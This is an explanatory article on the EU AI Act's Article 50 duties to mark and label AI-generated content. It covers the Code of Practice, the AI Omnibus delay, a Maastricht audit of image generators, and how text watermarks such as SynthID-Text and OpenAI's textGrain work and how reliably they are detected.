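# The EU AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated content (Article 50)

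## How a voluntary promise became a legal duty

Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets rules on telling people when they are dealing with an AI system or something an AI system made. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must mark what their systems generate so that software can recognise it as artificial. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. A deployer is a person or organisation using an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear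 authentic.

### Marks for machines, labels for people

Marking adds a machine-readable sign to the content that people looking at a photograph, for example, will usually not notice. Labelling tells people directly that the content is AI-generated, through an icon, a line of text or a spoken notice.

One of the two main ways providers can mark content is with signed metadata. An image file stores information about the picture, such as the tool that made it, alongside the pixels. A provider can record there that the image came from an AI system, but anyone can edit or delete the entry. Adding a cryptographic signature lets a reader check whether somebody has altered it. The main standard for this is C2PA, named after the industry coalition behind it. A signature does not stop anyone from removing the metadata, however. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch,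 van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) points out that social media platforms often strip metadata from uploads to save bandwidth and protect privacy.

The other way is a watermark, an imperceptible signal in the content itself. In a picture, this can be a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that a detector can find. The provider can add it to the finished image or earlier. Many image generators start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture, so a known pattern in the starting noise leaves a trace in the result. The watermark remains when someone strips the metadata, but only people with the detector can find it, and some companies keep theirs private. Watermarking text is much harder because the signal has to be in the choice of words.

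### What the companies promised, and what they delivered

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House, including a promise to develop provenance or watermarking systems for audio and visual content. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, twenty companies signed an accord against deceptive AI audio, video and images in that year's elections. The tools they proposed to use included watermarks and signed metadata. Neither pledge covered marks in text or provided for inspections or penalties.

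An audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues at Maastricht University recorded how much marking the public was getting before the law applied. They tested 50 widely used image generators: ten from companies running their own models, fifteen built on another company's model through a programming interface (API), ten hosted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and fifteen apps offering other people's models under their own brand. They generated at least two images with each system, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one from a prompt for a deepfake, normally of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then read the metadata, ran the publicly available detectors, and searched each system's documentation and code for mentions of marking.

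Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) put machine-readable marks on their images, though five of those marked only some images. Twelve used metadata, five of them following the C2PA standard. Eight used an invisible watermark, and Google's Gemini used both. Nine systems (18%) could put a visible label on the picture. Four (8%) always did so, while in the other five the label was optional or disappeared with a paid plan.

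The companies that signed the pledges probably kept them. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all signed in Washington, and their systems in the sample all marked their images. Eight of the ten companies running their own models used a mark, but the rate was lower for systems further removed from the model's developer: six of fifteen built on another company's API, three of fifteen under their own brand, and two of ten on Hugging Face. Marks that a developer used in its own app often did not carry over to apps built on the same model. The pledges failed mainly because they covered only a few large firms, while much of the market consisted of small apps whose makers had promised nothing and whose customers often preferred unmarked pictures.

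The 38% figure could be too low, because the researchers may have missed watermarks that providers never disclosed, and their workaround for apps without a download button may have lost metadata. On the other hand, they accepted a provider's documentation as sufficient evidence of a mark, and six of the nineteen systems relied only on plain metadata, which takes seconds to delete.

### Four instruments of unequal force

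The AI Act is binding law and applies directly in every EU member state. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, has the same force. It amends the Act and changes the timetable for marking.

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content is voluntary and creates no new duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final text on 10 June 2026. The code sets out practical measures that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged adequate for meeting the duties on marking and labelling.

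The Guidelines, which come last, set out the Commission's own interpretation of Article 50. They are not binding, but the law firm Faegre Drinker expects national authorities to use them as their primary reference when judging compliance (*EU AI Act*, 2026).

On 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the duties began, the Commission published the Guidelines but approved only their content. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), formal adoption would follow once all language versions were ready, and the Guidelines would apply only from then. The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted. However, it gives no adoption date separate from the July publication and offers versions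 in only 23 of the EU's 24 official languages, with Romanian missing. Formal adoption may well have happened by now, but the page is not conclusive. This makes little practical difference, since the text is non-binding either way and companies have had it since July.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the AI Omnibus |
| 17 December 2025 | First draft of the Code |
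| 3 March 2026 | Second draft of the Code |
| 10 June 2026 | Final Code |
| 8 and 9 July 2026 | Adequacy assessments of the Code |
| 20 July 2026 | Commission approves the content of the Guidelines and publishes them |
| 27 July 2026 | AI Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 applies |
| 2 December 2026 | Transition for marking by older systems ends |
| 2 February 2027 | Code signatories must have interoperable watermark detection in place |

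### Four months of grace

In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 a further six months, until 2 February 2027, to build in robust marking tools, according to the law firm CMS in *Digital omnibus on AI*. The legislators cut the extension to four months. Providers of those systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, as the law firm Steptoe sets out, while any system launched from 2 August onwards had to comply at once. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by White & Case, dates the amendment's entry into force to 27 July, six days before the original deadline would have applied to older systems too. Deployers got no extension for labelling.

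The official reason for delay was feasibility. Consultations had found that national authorities were being appointed late, that technical standards had gaps, and that people were confused about how the Act fits with other EU digital laws. Much of that has little to do with marking. The preamble to the European Union regulation links the late standards to the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which are a separate regime. A better argument for delay is that the final Code appeared 53 days before the duty applied, which left a provider that had sensibly waited for the final text little time to turn it into working software.

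One argument against delay is that a grace period for existing systems covers most of what people were using in August 2026. An unmarked image that one of those systems generated in October is still in circulation, and a detector will find no mark in it. The grace period also favours incumbents, since a newcomer launching on 3 August had to mark its output from the first day while established competitors could wait. The case for waiting looks weak for images, because eight of the ten large developers in the Maastricht audit already had some form of mark. It is stronger for text, because the earlier pledges had given companies no reason to build one.

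### What a signature buys

For companies that sign the Code, enforcement will focus on whether they follow it. The European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) presents this as giving companies more predictability, legal certainty across the EU and less paperwork. Faegre Drinker stress that signing is not a safe harbour, because the statutory duty remains and authorities can still investigate what a signatory has actually implemented.

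Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, a company that does not sign the Code has to demonstrate compliance through "alternative equivalently adequate means". Refusing to sign is not itself a breach, but the Commission has indicated that authorities are likely to scrutinize non-signatories more closely, with more frequent requests for information and demands for a detailed comparison between their measures and the Code's. Faegre Drinker concludes that not signing will likely be the more demanding route. If non-signatories have to explain each of their measures against the Code, then it is arguably the benchmark for everyone, even though signing is voluntary.

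National market surveillance authorities enforce the duty, along with the Commission's AI Office for systems under its supervision and the European Data Protection Supervisor where an EU institution is the provider or deployer. According to CMS, the Commission's original Omnibus proposal gave the AI Office direct supervision of systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and of systems built into very large platforms or search engines. Under that division, the AI Office would supervise the best-known chatbots, and national authorities would supervise most small apps.

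Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. The duty covers systems whose output is used in the EU, including open-source systems, wherever the company is based. Fines may be hard to collect from companies outside the EU. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only three of the 40 systems not hosted on Hugging Face had an EU-listed provider.

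### Who signed

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By 18 November, the European Commission's list had grown to 266. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as the image-model developer Black Forest Labs and the video company Synthesia. The deployers are more varied and include Lufthansa, Bulgari, the European Court of Auditors, the National Bank of Romania and some small Greek news sites.

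Meta signed the code of practice with a reservation. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Reinisch warned that a growing number of labels and disclosures could overwhelm people and add regulatory complexity for providers.

Apple, Amazon, xAI, Adobe, Midjourney, Stability AI, ElevenLabs and TikTok are not on the November list. Five of them (Adobe, Amazon, ElevenLabs, Stability AI and TikTok) had signed the Munich accord, which carried no legal consequences. Of the ten companies in the Maastricht audit that ran their own image models, only Google and OpenAI are on the November list.

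The absent companies may still mark their output. Of the 50 audited systems, only Adobe's Firefly had both a consistent machine-readable mark and a label that users could not switch off. Apple also seems to be moving toward marking its output. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that Google's watermark detector will work on Apple's models "soon".

### Up to the December deadline

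The clearest change since August concerns text, which the voluntary pledges had left out. Anthropic announced in *How Claude's text watermark works*, published on 14 August 2026, that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the AI Act. According to CyberInsider, models launched in the EU from 2 August carry the mark from release, older models were to follow during the transition, and the marking applies worldwide.

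OpenAI moved later and more narrowly. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, dated 5 October, set out a phased approach and called text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that API customers could opt in immediately, and that text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex would carry the mark in the EU within weeks.

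Regulators have been quieter in public. The AI Board's agenda for 17 September included enforcement priorities and the new transparency duties, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026). The grace period ended on 2 December, the day a new ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images took effect, as *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) noted. No fine or formal investigation over marking appears to have become public by then, though an authority could have opened a case without announcing it. There would have been few targets, because the marking duty did not apply to systems already on the market before August until that day.

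## What must be marked, and what must be disclosed

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Article 50(4) sets out a separate duty for deployers.

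### A mark and a way to read it

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a mark is machine-readable if software can easily recognise and extract it without human help. A visible caption does not meet this test, though a provider may add one. The provider can apply the mark inside the model, during generation or afterwards. It can use marking technology from the model's developer or a specialist firm, but it remains responsible for the result. For the small apps in the Maastricht audit that ran on another company's model, the maker of each app counts as its provider and is therefore responsible for the marking.

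The word "detectable" adds a second requirement. A mark that nobody outside the company can read does not comply, so the provider must also make a detector available and give its results in a form people can understand. Article 50(5) requires this information to be given "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". For marks, the European Commission takes first exposure to be the moment when someone opens the detector to check a piece of content. This reading is generous to providers, because they comply even if someone scrolls past a marked picture without suspecting that it is AI-generated.

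### Four qualities and no pass mark

The Act does not define the four qualities. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, defines each one and describes how companies that sign the Code should demonstrate it.

| Quality | Meaning in the Code | How a signatory demonstrates it |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Marks and detector together let people distinguish the system's output from other content | People can access the detector's results and understand them; there is no numerical measure |
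| Reliability | The detector accurately separates the system's output from other content | Error rates on unaltered content of varying length, size and subject matter |
| Robustness | Performance holds up under ordinary alterations and deliberate attacks | Error rates after changes such as compression, cropping, paraphrasing or filming a screen, and after attempts to remove or copy the mark |
| Interoperability | Detection works across systems and companies, whatever marking technique each one uses | Established standards for metadata, with a solution for watermark detectors to follow |

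Neither the Act nor the Code sets a figure for any of these. Signatories must show low error rates, but until recognised benchmarks exist they rely on their own tests, which the authorities can review. One company might report a false-positive rate (the share of unmarked content that a detector wrongly reports as marked) of one in a hundred, while another reports one in a million. An inspector could not use the Code to decide whether the first rate was too high.

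Under the same sentence of the Act, providers must meet this standard only as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the limitations of each type of content, the costs and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The law therefore requires more of an image generator than of a chatbot, and will require more of both as marking techniques improve.

The European Commission has tried to stop this from becoming a general excuse. A provider need not use a technique that is still experimental or that nobody offers on the market. But feasibility is judged objectively, so a start-up cannot call an available technique infeasible because it lacks the engineers to install it. Cost counts mainly where marking would do little to help people recognise AI content. On this basis, the Guidelines excuse some strictly technical output, such as engineering designs, if only a fixed group of professionals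 inside the companies concerned will see it. They may also excuse unrecorded live content in a video game, if marking is infeasible and the players know that AI is generating it.

This is a sensible way to write a rule for technology that is still changing, but it limits the duty to mark text to what available text watermarks can do.

### Two layers, with exceptions

The Code specifies techniques for meeting the relative standard. According to the Code, no single technique currently meets all four requirements for most content. Signatories must therefore put at least two marks on audio, images, video and "containerised" text (text inside a file format such as PDF or Word). One is digitally signed, timestamped metadata recording that the content is AI-generated or manipulated. The other is an imperceptible watermark.

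Bontcheva and colleagues assess the marks together, so each can make up for a weakness in the other. The watermark can survive when someone strips the metadata, and the metadata follows open standards that different companies' software can read.

The two-layer rule comes only from the Code. Article 50(2) does not mention layers, and the Guidelines allow a single technique if it meets the requirements. Even a signatory may use one mark if it can prove to the authorities that the results are at least as good.

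The Code also accepts a single layer in two cases. The first is a physical product that generates mainly instructions in a closed environment, such as a car's navigation system, provided that technical measures keep the output from leaving the product. The second is free-form text, meaning bare characters with no file format that could carry metadata, as in a chat window. For this text, the watermark is the only layer. The same chatbot answer therefore needs one mark on the screen and two if the system exports it as a PDF. Web pages are hard to classify, because the Code's glossary gives HTML files as an example of containerised text and the text shown on a website as an example of free-form text.

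Text shorter than 200 tokens needs no watermark. A token is a word or part of a word that a language model produces as a single unit, so 200 tokens is roughly 150 English words. The drafters chose this minimum because current techniques can watermark text of that length with at least basic reliability, and they expect the minimum to fall as methods improve.

Together with the exception for free-form text, the floor leaves a lot of troublesome content unmarked. A fake product review, a reply on social media or a fraudulent text message is often shorter than 150 words and has no metadata. The Guidelines have no 200-token floor and exclude only much shorter output, such as single words and image captions. A 100-word review is therefore within the scope of Article 50(2), even though the Code requires no mark on it. A provider would presumably argue that marking it reliably is not yet feasible.

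Another approach is to keep records of the output. With logging, a provider stores its output word for word and searches the store when someone submits a text. With fingerprinting, it stores a condensed description of each image or recording, which can still match after the content is altered. The preamble to the Act mentions both techniques, but under the Code they are optional extras and do not suffice alone. The main problem is probably that neither puts anything into the content itself, so nobody can check a picture without access to the records. Logging also means keeping copies of what people generated. The Code acknowledges the trade-offs with privacy and security, and the difficulty and cost of keeping such records at scale.

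### How much AI is enough

Content that is partly human-made can still need a mark, depending on how much the AI system contributed. Article 50(2) exempts changes that do not substantially alter the user's material, as well as assistance with standard editing. The European Commission's test is whether a change affects the content's meaning, style or intent.

Spell-checking, minor cropping, noise removal and the colouring of black-and-white film need no mark. Neither does machine translation, even though the AI system generates every word. Summaries do need a mark, as do paraphrases that go beyond light polishing. The duty can apply to some of a program's outputs and not others. For example, an AI photo editor must mark a picture after replacing someone's face, but not after sharpening it.

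The marking duty does not cover source code, including the comments within it, because code is meant to run on a computer. It also does not cover messages that pass only between machines, as long as no person sees them. A song composed by an AI system must be marked, but a music playlist need not be, because selecting and ranking existing songs creates nothing new.

The marking duty clearly covers voice cloners, because the Guidelines list realistic speech in a specific person's voice among the changes that require marking. The Guidelines make an exception for assistive technology that lets people with disabilities communicate, including custom synthetic voices, because it does not change the meaning of what the person is saying.

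### Deepfakes of things that never existed

The deployer's first duty is to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. Under the Act's definition, a deepfake must resemble something "existing" and "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful", and both requirements need interpreting.

The European Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist or have existed, so a realistic video of an invented person can be a deepfake. This reading suits the rule's purpose, since an invented doctor can promote a useless medicine as convincingly as a copy of a real one, but it stretches the word "existing". Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and a deployer facing a fine could reasonably argue for a narrower reading.

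Even the broad reading does not cover a fantastical creature that has no potential to mislead. The Commission's examples include a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower and a cheese advertisement in which mice argue in human language.

To judge whether content falsely appears authentic, deployers have to consider the audience they can reasonably foresee, including children and elderly people who may be easier to mislead. The test does not depend on the deployer's intentions or on what an average viewer would believe. The setting also matters, because people do not expect everything in a film to be real. Placing unaltered actors in front of an AI-generated prairie does not create a deepfake, but de-aging an actor does, because the actor's appearance and performance are essential to how the audience perceives the film.

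The film's producer does benefit from a lighter rule. If a deepfake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", the deployer must still disclose it, but in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. Under the Code, a cinema could provide the notice at the point of sale, a gallery could print it in the exhibition leaflet, and a streaming service could place it beside the video. The Code also suggests putting the notice in the end credits, which is hard to reconcile with its requirement to inform people by the time they first see the deepfake.

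The word "evidently" limits this rule. A clearly satirical altered image of a politician qualifies, but a teleshopping video with synthetic customers does not. The European Commission applies the ordinary labelling rule to works that are both creative and informative.

People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers, so they do not have to label what they post. The Commission says this includes people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media. The exemption does not cover someone who regularly earns money from the activity or acts for an organisation. A platform that only hosts the post is not a deployer either. Someone acting privately could therefore post a convincing fake speech by a prime minister, and millions of people could watch it without anyone having a duty under Article 50 to label it. This is probably the largest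 gap in the labelling duty, although the provider of the AI system still has to mark the file and other laws may apply.

### Text that somebody has checked

Deployers must also label AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission interprets public interest broadly, to include politics, health, consumer safety, and economic, scientific or cultural developments open to public debate. The duty covers an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, and AI-edited investor information on a listed company's website. It does not cover a fantasy novel, or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it.

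No label is necessary if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A cursory sign-off does not count as review or editorial control. Human reviewers need relevant knowledge, and they must examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar or having a second AI system review the text is not enough. If someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the sign-off, the exception no longer applies.

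These conditions will be hard to enforce. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures and professional standards, as the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) notes. Other signatories need an internal policy that identifies who is responsible and describes how review works. But the Code does not require them to document individual reviews, so an inspector who suspects that an editor approved articles without reading them properly may find no record to check. Even when the review is thorough, readers may never learn that AI wrote the article, but they will have someone to hold responsible, whose contact details should be easy to find.

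### What the label looks and sounds like

A label has to be noticeable without a special tool or a click. The Code offers an EU icon with the capital letters "AI". One version adds the word "generated", another adds "modified", and a basic version lets deployers add their own text or an interactive layer. In user tests across several member states, the icons with a word beside the letters were more noticeable and clearer.

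The icon is free and optional. Signatories can design an equivalent, but its main visual element must be the letters "AI", or the national equivalent where language laws rule out English. Using the official icon does not by itself prove compliance, according to the CADE Project's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*. A publisher could still put it in the wrong place or show it too briefly.

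Under Article 50(5), people must receive the information by the time they first encounter the content. The European Commission applies this to each new person, so a notice at the start of a live broadcast is not enough for viewers who join late. The Code requires a label at the beginning of a deepfake video, at regular intervals where possible, and at least after interruptions such as advertising breaks. For text, the label can go near the headline.

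Audio deepfakes need a short spoken notice at the beginning, in plain language and in either English or the language of the recording. Long or live recordings should have reminders where appropriate. The Code also allows a recognisable sound to replace the words if the deployer takes steps to teach listeners what it means. If the listener has a screen, for example in a car or on a phone, a visual label must also appear.

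### One video, two duties

Suppose a news website uses an AI video generator to illustrate a flood in a real town. If the generator's provider follows the Code, the file contains signed metadata recording that the video is AI-generated. The provider also has to mark both the pictures and the sound, and offer a detector that can read the marks. A button for adding a visible label is optional under the Code.

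An editor at the website compares the video with reports from the town, trims it and approves it for publication. The website is the deployer, even if a freelancer generated the video under its direction. The video is a deepfake because it shows a real place and a plausible event, and visitors to a news site are likely to take it for genuine footage. The lighter rule for artistic works does not apply, because the video's purpose is to inform. The editor's review does not exempt the video either, because that exception covers only text. The website must show a noticeable label when the video starts.

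The European Commission says the website cannot rely on the provider's marks instead of a label, because viewers cannot immediately perceive those marks. Without a label, the website is in breach even if the provider marked the file correctly, and adding one would not remedy a provider's failure to mark the file. The article below the video needs no label, even if AI wrote all of it, as long as the editor reviewed it properly and the publisher takes editorial responsibility.

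## Whether a mark in text can be detected reliably

Compliance for text in a chat window depends only on the watermark. The best-documented method is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude.

### Choosing words with a secret key

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text changes where the randomness comes from. Take Anthropic's example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where "grey" and "overcast" would both do:

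1. The software combines a secret key with the preceding tokens, usually the last four, to give each candidate a score that looks random. In the simplest version the score is 0 or 1.
2. It draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities. A likely word can come up more than once, and "sugary" will almost never come up.
3. The candidates meet in a knockout tournament. The higher score wins each pairing, a coin toss settles ties, and each further round uses fresh scores.
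4. The winner becomes the next word, and the process starts again with new scores.

"Grey" might score 1 in one paragraph and 0 in the next because the preceding words are different, so the key doesn't consistently favour any word. A detector with the same key recalculates the score of every token and takes the average, without needing the model or the prompt. About half the tokens score 1 in unmarked text, and the share is higher in marked text. The provider decides how high the average must be before the detector reports a mark. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more marked text.

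### Why predictable text carries little signal

In a tournament with one round and two candidates, the size of the signal depends on C, the chance that both draws give the same token. When they do, the winner scores 1 half the time. When the draws differ, the winner scores 1 unless both candidates score 0, so it scores 1 three-quarters of the time. The overall chance of a 1 is therefore 1/2 + (1 − C)/4, and the second term is the bias that the detector tests for.

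If the only possible next words are "grey" and "overcast", and they are equally likely, C is 1/2 and the bias is 0.125. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word can only be "Mathematica", so C is 1 and the bias is zero. Each further round adds signal but also reduces the remaining choice, so ten rounds give less than ten times the bias.

### How long a text has to be

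Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, estimated how much text a detector needs if it may wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts and miss 5% of marked ones. Write b for the average bias and r for the share of tokens that somebody has replaced. With a four-token window, the number of scored tokens needed is about

n = 3.94 / (b² × (1 − r)¹⁰)

The 3.94 comes from the two error rates. The tenth power comes from how replaced tokens affect the scores. Each score depends on a token and the four before it, so one replacement can spoil five scores. With one token in ten replaced, only 59% of the scores (0.9⁵) still carry any signal. The detector cannot separate these from the spoiled scores, which therefore dilute the average. The length needed is inversely proportional to the square of the fraction that still carries signal, and squaring 0.9⁵ gives the tenth power.

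| Average bias | Unedited | One token in ten replaced | One in five replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 (two equally likely words at every step) | 250 | 720 | 2,350 |
| 0.095 | 440 | 1,250 | 4,070 |
| 0.047 (more predictable text) | 1,780 | 5,120 | 16,600 |

At a bias of 0.095, the average in one of the two kinds of simulated text, a detector needs roughly 330 English words to be reliable if the text is unedited, and 940 after light editing. The Code requires a watermark in texts of 200 tokens or more. At 200 tokens and that bias, the same formula implies that a detector would catch about 64% of unedited marked texts.

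Editing makes detection much less reliable. In their simulation, Delbianco and colleagues let the detector return "inconclusive" when the evidence fitted both marked and unmarked text. At 200 tokens, with one token in ten replaced, the detector confirmed the mark in 24% of marked texts. It returned "inconclusive" for about two thirds and wrongly reported the remaining tenth or so as unmarked.

Those results assume that the provider has calibrated the detector on text with the same amount of editing. A detector calibrated on clean text wrongly rejected between 80% and 99.8% of marked texts after 15% of the tokens were replaced, instead of the planned 10%. This may matter more in practice than the length formula, since people often edit a text before anyone disputes where it came from.

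The figure of 440 tokens is a rough guide, because the simulation used a single round, artificial word probabilities and random replacements. A real system with several rounds may need less text, while a thorough rewrite damages the mark more than replacing one token in ten.

### A test on real models

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, ran the public SynthID-Text software on two downloadable models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 question prompts, they generated one answer with the watermark and one without, starting from the same random seed. A third answer, unmarked and from a different seed, showed how much two answers differ even without a watermark. They did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten samples each.

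The watermark affected prose no more than changing the random seed did. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, changed by 0.3%. An AI judge that compared the answers blind gave the marked ones a win rate of 50.1% on one model and 51.5% on the other, with most pairs tied. For code, the results differed by model. On Gemma, 61.8% of marked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of unmarked ones. On Llama, 60.7% of marked programs passed, compared with 63.8% of unmarked ones, a small drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

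The detection results were much weaker. With the false-positive rate set at 1%, the detector caught 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens on both models, and 56% to 59% at 400 tokens. It was close to useless for code. Given one marked and one unmarked program, it would rank the marked one higher only 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Code often left so few options for the next token that over a quarter of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

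The prose figures are for unedited text, which makes detection easier, but other choices in the test made it harder. The researchers used the "non-distortionary" setting, which leaves the model's probabilities intact for any single answer but gives a weaker signal than the alternative. Their detector took a plain average, and the trained detector also included in the public software would probably do better. They tested only English prompts on two fairly small models, so results for Claude or Gemini could be better or worse.

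The Commission's Guidelines exclude source code from the marking duty, so on that reading a provider does not breach the duty if its generated code cannot be detected as such. Nemecek and colleagues treat code as subject to the same duty as prose, which would make their result for code a serious compliance problem.

The lack of results by language is a bigger gap, because the Act applies across a union with 24 official languages. Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations in eleven languages that found text quality and detectability both varied, and they know of no provider that has published results by language. A company could report good detection in English while missing most marked text in Estonian, and nobody outside the company would know. Ordinary AI detectors are also known to wrongly flag text by non-native English writers, but that is a separate problem, because those tools rely on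 style, whereas a watermark detector checks only for the key's pattern.

### Anthropic's watermark and its critics

Anthropic's plans became public on 11 August 2026. *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company had not published any detection tools at that point. It had not explained the method either, and users speculated about it. They objected that the watermark would degrade Claude's writing, especially its code, and that it might secretly identify them. Some said it was trivially easy to remove and others said it was impossible to escape, sometimes in the same threads. Some users cancelled their subscriptions.

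Anthropic answered on 14 August with the explainer that contains the weather example. Outsiders can check some of its replies and not others.

| Question | Anthropic's reply | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text contain hidden characters or cost extra tokens? | No | All of it; inspection so far supports the reply |
| Does the watermark lower quality? | It has no practical effect | Only the general method, on open models |
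| Can the mark identify a user? | No, neither the mark nor the key holds user information | Nothing, without an audit of the keys |
| Does the mark survive editing? | Light editing probably leaves it; a complete rewrite does not | The general method, or Claude itself with access to the detector |

Anthropic would have to release output from the same Claude model with and without the watermark to settle whether the watermark affects quality. The nearest evidence from a deployed system comes from Google, which compared user ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked text across nearly twenty million Gemini responses and found no significant difference. However, Google ran the test itself and published only the totals.

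Surveillance through watermarks is harder to rule out. SynthID-Text as published carries no message, but a company could give each customer a different key and identify the source of a text by checking which key matches. There is no evidence that Anthropic does this, but outsiders could not tell from its output if it did.

404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* objected that the method treats words as interchangeable, which good writers do not do. No test of average quality can answer that objection. It is a fair complaint about machine writing, but it also applies to text without a watermark, where a random number would still have chosen between "grey" and "overcast".

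A more practical concern is that a detector may flag human writing that Claude has only tidied up. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gave the example of a press officer who drafts a release and has Claude clean up, translate or format it. Anthropic says the watermark can be placed only in words that Claude chooses, so a proofread text may contain too few of them for the mark to register. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a detector would flag a speech that a person wrote and Claude translated, even though the Guidelines do not require providers to mark machine translation. Anthropic accepts that the mark shows only that Claude was probably involved, not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it.

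Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. The rollout to older models continued into the last weeks of the transition. Anthropic added Claude Opus 3 to *How Claude marks AI-generated content* between 10 November and 3 December. The 3 December version warns that six older models may not mark text reliably when developers change certain settings.

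### OpenAI's different method

OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it. Nemecek and colleagues recount two of its reasons: even a low false-positive rate would wrongly flag many texts at OpenAI's scale, and the burden would fall more heavily on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI help. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (June 2026) backed the Code but described marks only for images, and asked that the Code "stay grounded in methods that work in practice".

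The text watermark OpenAI announced in October is called textGrain (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). It also covers code (Bonk, 2026, *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*), which is more than the Guidelines require.

textGrain sorts the vocabulary into groups, uses the key to score them, and tilts the choice towards groups with higher scores. A built-in limit controls how much of the model's randomness the key can take over, so that answers to the same prompt stay varied. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved that the design has a cost. They considered ever longer texts of n tokens, in which the share of tokens still carrying the mark shrinks like n⁻ᵖ and the chance that the model departs from its likeliest token shrinks like n⁻ᑫ. In the basic version of textGrain,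 no detector can find the mark once p + q exceeds 1/2. For Gumbel-max, an older scheme by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the limit is 2p + q = 1.

For unedited text p is zero, so textGrain stops being detectable once q exceeds 1/2, while Gumbel-max remains detectable until q reaches 1. If the text does not become more predictable as it gets longer, q is zero and both schemes have the same limit. textGrain's weakness is therefore specific to very predictable text. It is avoidable, at least in theory, because Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee constructed a toy scheme that preserves as much randomness as textGrain and remains detectable where textGrain does not. These limits do not give a detection rate for a short text such as a 200-token email.

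According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Rijo, its detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages with a false-positive target of 1%, and 17% after a quarter of the words have changed. The 80% rate is twice what Nemecek and colleagues measured for SynthID-Text at the same length. But the results can't be used to judge which watermark is better, because the two tests used different models and texts, and OpenAI chose those for its own test.

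### Who may use the detectors

On 20 November, Stellman noted in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026) that most people still had no way to test a text for Claude's mark. By early December Anthropic was offering its detector in a private preview. Applications were open to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups, and selected businesses that need to check their own output. OpenAI is also starting with researchers for text, although its tools for checking images and audio are public.

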